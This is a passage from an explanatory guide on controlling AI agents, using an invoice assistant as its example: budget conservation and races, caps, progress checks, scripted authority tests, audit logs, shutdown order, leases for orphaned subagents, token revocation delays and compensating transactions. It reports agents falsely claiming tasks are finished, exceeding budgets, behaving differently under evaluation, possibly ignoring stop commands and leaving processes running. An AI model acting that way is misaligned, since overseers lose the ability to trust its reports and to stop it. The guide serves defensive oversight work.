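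Each check in the middle column was correct when the subagent made it. The problem is a race, an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous steps happen. The overrun may not appear in the ledger. If every subagent calculates 10 − 4 and writes back the answer, the ledger shows $6 left after they have committed $20.

The company can avoid this race by dividing the money before the subagents start. The rule for this is conservation, which requires that

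*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ + the parent's own spending ≤ *B*

where *B* is the parent's budget and each *b* is the budget of one subagent. The same rule applies again when a subagent divides its share.

Attenuation doesn't limit subagents' combined spending. If a parent with a $10 budget lets each of five subagents spend up to $10, each is within the parent's limit, but together they can spend $50.

Fixed shares are simple, but they allocate money poorly when tasks differ in cost. If each subagent gets $2, one may run out while another returns $1.50. A shared budget works better in that case, provided that reservations are atomic.

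### How well the Token Budgets library works

Khan tested these ideas with Token Budgets, a library written in Rust. Rust's compiler can reject code that copies a value or uses it after handing it over, and the library applies this rule to budgets. Code that gives part of a budget to a subagent and then tries to spend the original again doesn't compile.

In the main test, concurrent code without proper locking overspent in all 30 runs. Three correctly written versions, including an ordinary Python counter with a correct lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. The faulty version was deliberately written with a race condition, so the test doesn't measure how often developers make this mistake. But 11 entries in Khan's catalogue of overruns document the same pattern.

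A single agent doesn't need the library, because a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. Most companies should therefore start with a counter and a lock, especially since none of the 21 projects in Khan's survey is written in Rust. The library's advantage is that developers can't forget to include the lock.

In another 160 runs with live models, the library never exceeded a cap or wrongly refused a call. But its default estimates averaged 6.2 times the actual cost. At roughly that rate, a company that spends $500 a day would reserve about $3,000. High estimates also block calls that the budget could cover. If each call in the race reserved $4 but cost only $1, all five would fit within the $10, but the harness would refuse three until it had settled an earlier one.

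Using earlier calls to improve the estimate lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost without slowing the calls. Counting tokens exactly brought it close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem. Khan reports that providers bill for reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, so a call can cost more than the amount reserved for it. For models with hidden reasoning, the provider's limit on reasoning has to be the main control. The method also depends on accurate usage reports, and a cancelled response may not produce a final report, so someone should regularly compare the ledger with the provider's bill.

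### Agent Contracts and Bounded Autonomy

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) combines several limits in one specification with seven parts: the input, the required output, the permitted skills, the resource limits, the time allowed, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. The paper's example limits are 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, ten rounds, ten web searches, 300 seconds of computing and $5. Reaching any of these limits ends the contract.

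Every contract finishes as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. These labels would help the invoice company, because if it records only that a run "ended," it can't distinguish a resolved mismatch from an exhausted budget.

Ye and Tan report 90% fewer tokens and 525 times less variance in workflows that repeat until the result is good enough. A limit on rounds cuts off the longest runs, so it would reduce both token use and variance even if the agents worked no better. A buyer should also ask how many results still met the quality target. In the tests with several agents, no subagent received a larger budget than its parent had available. Khan compared Agent Contracts with the Rust library and the Python counter at one tight cap, and all three performed about equally well.

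Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, start from attacks on the bill. One study they cite found that such attacks could make a query up to 658 times as expensive. Their system, published in November, is stricter about what an agent must achieve before it gets more money:

1. Trusted software outside the agent loads a fixed plan for the task. Each subtask has permitted tools, a completion test that the agent cannot see, and its own token account.
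2. When a subtask becomes ready, it receives one budget, based on normal runs and the size of its first request. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew it.
3. A gateway reserves the maximum cost before every model call and settles the actual cost afterwards.
4. The software checks the business system to confirm that the subtask is complete before it releases the next one.
5. If a subtask fails or runs out of money, it may draw on a shared recovery fund. The fund is limited, nobody can reset it during the run, and the number of attempts is limited too.

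This would end the two-cent loop. The assistant could start new subagents for invoice 4471, but they would all draw on the same account. Once that account and the recovery fund were empty, the run would stop and a person would see the mismatch.

Chen and colleagues report that the system kept total token use within its bound, reduced the effect of attacks and preserved performance on normal tasks. Those results assume that the gateway sees every call and that the provider enforces the output limit. In Khan's analysis, the second assumption fails for hidden reasoning. The design also needs a fixed plan and a clear test of completion. A company can write both for matching an invoice to an order, but would find it much harder for a task such as finding out why its suppliers are unhappy.

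### Choose a cap from past runs

The company should record the full cost of each run by type of task. In Anthropic's kit, one usage field covers only the main agent, so the builder has to use the total that includes all subagents. A cap based on the main agent alone would be too low for any task that uses subagents.

Suppose the invoice assistant's last 1,000 payment questions cost 10 cents on average, and 990 of them cost less than 40 cents. A cap of $1 per question would leave room for unusual ones. A monthly clean-up of 80 invoices needs its own, higher cap, because a single cap for both tasks would either stop every clean-up or let a simple question loop for hours.

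Even with a cap on each run, the total bill can be large. If 200 employees each ask five questions a day, the normal daily cost is $100, but if all 1,000 runs reached a $1 cap, it would be $1,000. A daily cap of $200 would catch a fault that affects every run. The company also needs the per-run cap, because without it one bad run could use up the whole day's budget by 9 a.m.

Past costs can be misleading if an earlier cap stopped runs at, say, 50 cents, because the record won't show what the longer runs would have cost. A new model, a longer prompt or a price change also makes old figures less useful, so the company should review its caps after each of these.

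### Stop when nothing is getting done

A stuck run may continue for a long time before it reaches a spending cap. A progress check can stop it earlier if the harness measures progress in the outside system. The agent's own report isn't reliable enough, because it may describe a task as finished or nearly finished when it isn't.

For the monthly clean-up, the harness could count unresolved invoices and stop the run after ten rounds without a new lowest count. With 80 invoices, the count can fall at most 80 times, so the run can last no more than

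80 × 10 = 800 rounds

The check therefore also limits the number of rounds, as long as nobody adds invoices during the run. It requires a new lowest count because a loop can keep changing things without making progress. In the warehouse story, every round moved some pallets, so a test for "any change" would have let the loop continue.

This check will sometimes stop an agent that is reading a long contract before it fixes anything. A company can allow more rounds for such tasks or ask a person before stopping them. Open-ended research may have no sensible count, in which case the harness can require a person's attention after a fixed amount of activity. In Claude Desktop, for example, a coding session can send 20 messages to other sessions before it waits for the user to type again.

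### What to do at the limit

The harness should reserve part of the budget for the end of the run. Ye and Tan suggest warning the agent when it has used 80% of any limit, so it can finish the current item and write a summary. Telling a model its remaining budget helps it plan but doesn't enforce the limit. Ye and Tan cite research that found models often exceed a tight budget given in the prompt.

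Turn limits need similar headroom. In Anthropic's kit, the final answer counts as a turn, so a limit that covers only the tool calls ends the run with an error and no answer.

| Response at the limit | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return partial work | The finished items are useful by themselves | Someone mistakes them for the complete result |
| Ask a person for more | The work is valuable and progress is visible | People approve every extension |
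| Stop immediately | The run is repeating itself or changing outside systems | Some changes remain half finished |

When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and the parent agent can resume the subagent. This is convenient for long tasks, but it lets a model decide whether to continue. Whoever builds the invoice assistant should count each resumption against one overall limit that only a person can raise.

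An agent's request for more money should include the number of items finished, the cost so far, the reason for the delay and the extra amount needed. "Resolved 61 of 80 invoices for $12 and needs about $4 more" is a reasonable request, but "Still working on invoice 4471 after 40 attempts" is a reason to stop. Extending the budget shouldn't raise the limit on bank account changes.

### The cost of stopping too early

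Some runs that reach a cap would have succeeded if it had been slightly higher. Stopping them wastes what the company has already spent, and someone has to finish the work by hand. People also tend to raise or remove a cap they keep reaching, just as they broaden permissions that are too narrow for their work.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily questions reach the $1 cap. Spending up to another dollar on each would cost at most $10. If the agent then answers four of them, and each answer saves $8 of an employee's time, the company saves $32. If it answers only one, the company saves $8, which is less than the extra spending. The money already spent doesn't affect this choice, because the company can't get it back either way.

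Ye and Tan cite work by Liu and colleagues in which higher limits on tool calls did not by themselves improve the agents' performance. The company can test whether a higher limit helps with its own tasks by letting a small, random sample of runs that reach the cap continue to a second limit while someone watches. If many of them finish, the cap is too low for that type of task. If they mostly repeat earlier steps, the company should fix the loop before it spends more.

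## Test the system, and stop and undo a run that goes wrong

A permission or cap that nobody has ever triggered may not work. Before launch, the invoice company should write down what counts as a pass, then try to break each of its rules in a test copy of the system with dummy suppliers.

| Test | How to run it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| A low-privilege user asks for a forbidden record | Under an ordinary employee's login, request a supplier outside that employee's 500 | The database refuses and logs the employee's name |
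| A subagent acts outside its task | Make a "reader" try to edit a supplier, propose a payment and start another agent | All three attempts fail and no record changes |
| A tool fails forever | Make the supplier look-up return an error every time | The run ends within its limit, reports a failure and leaves nothing running |
| Subagents compete for one budget | Have five subagents reserve $4 each from $10 at the same moment | Exactly two succeed, every time |
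| A destructive call | In a copy of production, use the agent's credential to request deletion of the supplier table | The system refuses or holds the request |
| Someone revokes a run | Cancel a run while two subagents are working | No action succeeds after the delay the company has promised |

The failing tool needs several versions. One should return the same error each time, another should reword the error each time, and a third should never respond. A check for repeated calls may catch the first and miss the others.

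The budget test needs many repetitions because a race condition depends on timing. If the fault appears in one attempt in 50, 30 attempts have a 55% chance of missing it (0.98³⁰), but 200 attempts have only a 2% chance. Adding a short pause between the check and the subtraction makes the fault much easier to trigger.

The copy used to test the destructive call should have the same permission settings as production but different credentials. The tester should first confirm that those credentials fail in production, since PocketOS's agent was also supposed to be working in a test environment. If the deletion goes through, the test has failed, but staff can still time a restore.

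A system that refuses everything would pass most of these tests, so the company should also run ordinary tasks under the same settings and confirm that they still succeed.

### Script the agent's worst output

Tests of authority should use a short script in place of the model. The script sends the harness the same kind of structured request that a model would, but with the most harmful contents the tester can think of. The harness, permission settings and test databases stay as they will be at launch. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph this way, so their result didn't depend on whether an attack would work on a particular model.

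Testing with a live model gives weaker evidence than a scripted test because the model may never attempt the forbidden action. If an agent misbehaved in 1% of runs, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). At 1,000 questions a day, the same agent would misbehave about ten times. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The result of a scripted test doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it remains valid when the company changes models, provided that the code and permissions stay the same.

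But the assistant can pass every scripted test and still make ordinary errors, such as misreading a digit in an account number, choosing the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, or reporting that it has finished when it hasn't. Its permissions allow each of these actions. The tests also can't measure how often a person will approve a bad request.

Measuring those errors requires the live model. The company can give it past tasks with known answers, run each one several times, and compare the final database with the correct version. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends varying the tools, the model and the presence of other agents. It also suggests chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of the system while agents work. No set of past tasks will cover everything employees ask for, so the agencies' advice to start with little access and add more gradually also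 makes sense.

### What public guidance asks for

Companies can compare their test plans with the public documents below. None of these binds a private company by itself, but a contract or a regulator could require one.

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, published a new edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection is first, excessive agency third and unbounded consumption sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. It was sixth in the previous edition. OWASP's entry for that edition, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, recommended that the receiving system authorise each request instead of leaving the decision to the model. The first two tests above check whether the receiving system does this.

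For its new list, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says the ranking and the incidents match most clearly on excessive agency. That is a good reason to start there, although the incidents include only those that somebody noticed and reported.

OWASP's separate list for agentic applications dates from December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says it covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. Someone approving the invoice assistant should use both lists, because the assistant is both a language-model application and an agent. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, a voluntary standard for enforcing controls while agents run.

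The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to revoke agents' keys, handle delegation, keep tamper-proof logs and tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. Their paper is a draft for discussion and sets no requirements. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offers a summary of the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September executive order told US agencies to use in place of "AI".)

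NIST also plans versions of its main catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. So far, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offers only an outline for predictive systems. Neither of these agent projects has produced finished guidance, so if a vendor describes its agent as "NIST compliant", the buyer should ask which document the vendor means.

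Australia has gone further with its own government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* covers kill switches, rollback and the removal of old agents, and warns that agents that aren't shut down properly may keep their access.

| Document | Status | Who should follow it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's two lists | Advice | Anyone building or buying these systems |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Advice from six cyber agencies | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
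| NIST's paper on agent identity | Draft questions | Nobody yet |
| NIST's controls for agents | Planned | Nobody yet |
| Australia's addendum | Best-practice guidance that agencies are "expected to apply" | Australian government agencies |
| Secure decommissioning, in the standard it extends | A "must" | Australian government agencies |

The cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and it is hard to describe editing bank details that way. The invoice company is free to go ahead, but whoever approves the assistant should record why they departed from the advice.

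### What a log must contain

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. To allow them, the invoice company needs a log detailed enough to reconstruct the whole chain, for example from an employee's request to correct a supplier's phone number, through the assistant, to the subagent that was given the job.

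| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The user and the request | Employee 57, request 881: "Update the printing firm's phone number from its latest letter" |
| Each agent and what started it | The assistant, started by employee 57; a "corrector", started by the assistant |
| The authority passed on | Token 3041, made from token 3040; may edit this supplier's phone number until 10:05 |
| The action | Edit the phone number of supplier 212 at 10:02 |
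| The source of the new value | Letter 6620 |
| The decision | The database allowed it under token 3041 |
| The result | The old number, the new number, and the record's new version, 8 |

Most of these entries match the elements that Surapani and colleagues use to describe a tool call. The log should also record the result, because nobody can restore the old number without knowing what it was. It should identify each token but never contain the token itself, since anyone who can read the log could then use it. Refused requests should be logged too, because a sudden run of refusals may be the earliest sign of trouble.

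A company can miss a problem even with detailed logs if each system keeps its own. For example, it might change a supplier's bank account on Monday because of a forged email, without making the confirmation call, and its payments agent might then pay the supplier's next invoice on Friday.

| Log | Entry | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The records agent read a supplier's email | It reads all of them |
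| Supplier database | The records agent changed an account number | It has permission to do so |
| Payment system | The payments agent paid an approved supplier | The amount matches a real invoice |
| Bank | The company sent a transfer | The instruction was valid |

An investigator can connect these entries through the supplier record if the payment entry includes the version of the record that supplied the account number. Looking up that version will show that the number came from an unconfirmed email. A shared request ID won't connect the entries because Monday's and Friday's runs began separately.

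A fictional exercise, Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), shows another way that relying on one log can mislead a team. A support agent called Harbor changes hotel bookings for 19 customers who hadn't requested any changes. Its log contains 214 changes, all made under one vaguely worded support ticket, so the team suspects that the agent misunderstood the ticket. The team then finds in the API's own log that, almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed, someone had used Harbor's credential from an unfamiliar address to export every customer's guest records. The team also finds a second credential with the same name, which a former contractor's account had created.

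Comparing logs, as in the permissions audit, can also reveal this problem. If the supplier database's log has an entry under the assistant's credential with no match in the harness's log, someone else may have the credential, or a forgotten script may still be using it. Each entry needs to include the credential's unique ID, because a name alone would not have distinguished Harbor's two credentials.

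Agents should not be able to edit any of these logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping agents in environments from which they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

### The order of a shutdown

Suppose the assistant is running the monthly clean-up with four subagents when an employee notices that it is copying contact details to the wrong suppliers. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because the model might not obey and its subagents wouldn't receive the message. The company needs to act outside the model, in this order:

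1. **Stop new agents from starting.** The harness should check a single switch before every new run, subagent and retry, including those that come from queues and triggers. If staff stop the subagents first, the parent may treat each one as a failure and start a replacement.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** This includes the parent's token, every token made from it, and anything that can renew them.
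3. **Stop the subagents and the parent.** Staff should work from the harness's list of everything that began with the original request, because the parent may have lost track of its own subagents.
4. **Find what the run left behind.** This may include scheduled jobs, queued messages and background scripts like the ones Ash started in the *Agents of Chaos* study.
5. **Undo or compensate for completed actions.** A person should do this with a separate credential, after listing which changes the run finished and which it left incomplete.

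Revoking a credential stops the harm but can destroy a lead in the investigation, as Synergetic Solutions points out. If the agent isn't changing anything, staff can first take a few minutes to copy the logs and the list of running processes. If it is still damaging records, they should revoke the credential first. Disabling a credential is better than deleting it, because the company can still see who created it and when.

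Someone also has to decide whether to stop the agent. Harbor answers real customers, so stopping it delays their requests. The invoice company should choose the person who makes this decision, and a deputy, before launch. It should also plan how staff will process urgent invoices by hand, since people will hesitate to use a switch that stops all payments.

The company can shut down only the agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share an environment and none can control all of it. If the assistant has passed a question to a supplier's agent, the company can withdraw any access it gave that agent, but only the supplier can shut it down. The contract with the supplier should therefore specify whom to call and how quickly they must respond.

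### Orphaned subagents

An orphaned subagent keeps working after its parent has ended. This can happen when the parent crashes, reaches its limit, or when someone kills its process but not the separate processes it started. The subagent still has its task and its token, so it continues the work, such as correcting supplier records, until it finishes. It then sends its report to a parent that no longer exists, and nobody reads it.

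One solution is a lease, a short permission to keep working that the harness must renew. Suppose each lease lasts 30 seconds and the harness renews it only while the original run is active. When the run ends, every subagent loses its permission within 30 seconds, including any that nobody knows about. The enforcement point has to check the lease before each tool call, because a faulty subagent that checks its own lease may not stop.

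Leases don't cover a script that calls other systems directly, so someone still has to look for orphans. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. A running agent needs an explanation if it isn't in the register or if its original request finished days ago. When Australian government agencies decommission a system, the Digital Transformation Agency counts dealing with each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs as part of the work.

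### Why revoked permissions keep working

Revoking a permission changes an entry on one server, which has no effect on a system that never checks that entry again. For example, the harness might check at 10:00 that an employee may edit suppliers, save the result and use it for the rest of the task. If the company removes the employee's access at 10:05, the agent can continue because the harness is still using the result from 10:00.

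The Australian Signals Directorate calls this a stale "allow" decision and gives a hypothetical example. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its support agent and checks permissions only at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the saved decisions, so the attacker can use account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

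Signed tokens can cause the same delay. A database can verify a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but the database won't learn that someone has revoked the token. If an agent acts once every *d* seconds and its permission lasts another *L* seconds, it can take up to

*L* / *d*

more actions. A 15-minute token lasts 900 seconds. With one action every two seconds, an agent whose token was new when the company revoked it can still take 900 / 2 = 450 actions.

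| Arrangement | Longest delay | Further actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, never rechecked | 900 seconds | 450 |
| 5-minute token, never rechecked | 300 seconds | 150 |
| 15-minute token, rechecked every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 |
| Any token, rechecked before every action | None | None, apart from a request already in progress |

If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, an agent with a 15-minute token can take an average of 225 more actions. But 20 subagents with new tokens could take 9,000 actions between them. These figures assume that revocation also prevents renewal. If an agent can still exchange its old token for a new one, it can keep acting indefinitely.

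Rechecking every action is the safest choice, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends it. But every action then depends on the server that runs the check. If that server fails, the company must either stop its agents or let them work unchecked. The invoice assistant could reasonably reuse a check's result for 30 seconds when it reads a payment date, but it should recheck before every change and not make the change if it gets no response.

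Builders may have to add this themselves, because none of the nine standards that Dantuluri and Sundi rated fully provides revocation that promptly reaches the systems enforcing it, and only four partly do. In their own broker, revoking a token also invalidates every token made from it. In a test, the broker refused a subagent's token after the parent agent's token was revoked. A company can repeat that test with a real subagent running to check the last row of its test plan.

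### The harm of stopping halfway

Quick revocation can interrupt a change between two steps. Suppose the assistant is merging a duplicate supplier record into the correct one. It copies the duplicate's unpaid invoices, moves a scheduled payment, closes the duplicate and emails the supplier its new reference number. If the run stops after the first step, the same invoices appear on two active records, and the company might pay them twice.

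When all the steps take place in one database, they can run as a transaction. The database then applies all of them or none, and automatically reverses an unfinished set. The merge also involves a step in a payment system and an email, which the database can't reverse, so the merge needs checkpoints and compensating transactions.

A checkpoint is a saved record of the work's progress. The harness should write one before each step ("starting to move the payment") and another after it ("moved the payment"). If only the first was saved, the step may or may not have happened, so someone has to check the payment system. If each step has a unique ID, the payment system can recognise and ignore a request that the harness repeats when it resumes the work.

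A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets a completed one. The company should write one for each step before launch and, if a run goes wrong, execute those for the completed steps in reverse order.

| Step | Compensating transaction | What it may not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the unpaid invoices | Remove the copies | A copy that someone has already paid |
| Move the scheduled payment | Move it back | A payment that has already left the bank |
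| Close the duplicate | Reopen it | Work that staff did while it was closed |
| Email the supplier | Send a correction | The supplier has already read the first email |

The email comes last because the company can't take it back. When the least reversible step is last, a run that is interrupted before it leaves only changes that staff can usually repair.

Like restoring a backup, compensation can erase later work, such as an employee's correction. The system should make the repair only if the record still contains what the agent wrote, and otherwise ask a person. Sometimes a full repair is impossible. Even if the gym's staff had put the removed customer back on the waiting list, a place in a class might have gone to someone else in the meantime.

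Whether to let a change finish depends on the reason for stopping. If the assistant has reached its budget, the harness can give the merge another eight seconds to finish its four steps. If someone may have hijacked the assistant, the remaining steps could be part of the attack, so the company should stop the assistant at once and repair the half-finished merge by hand.
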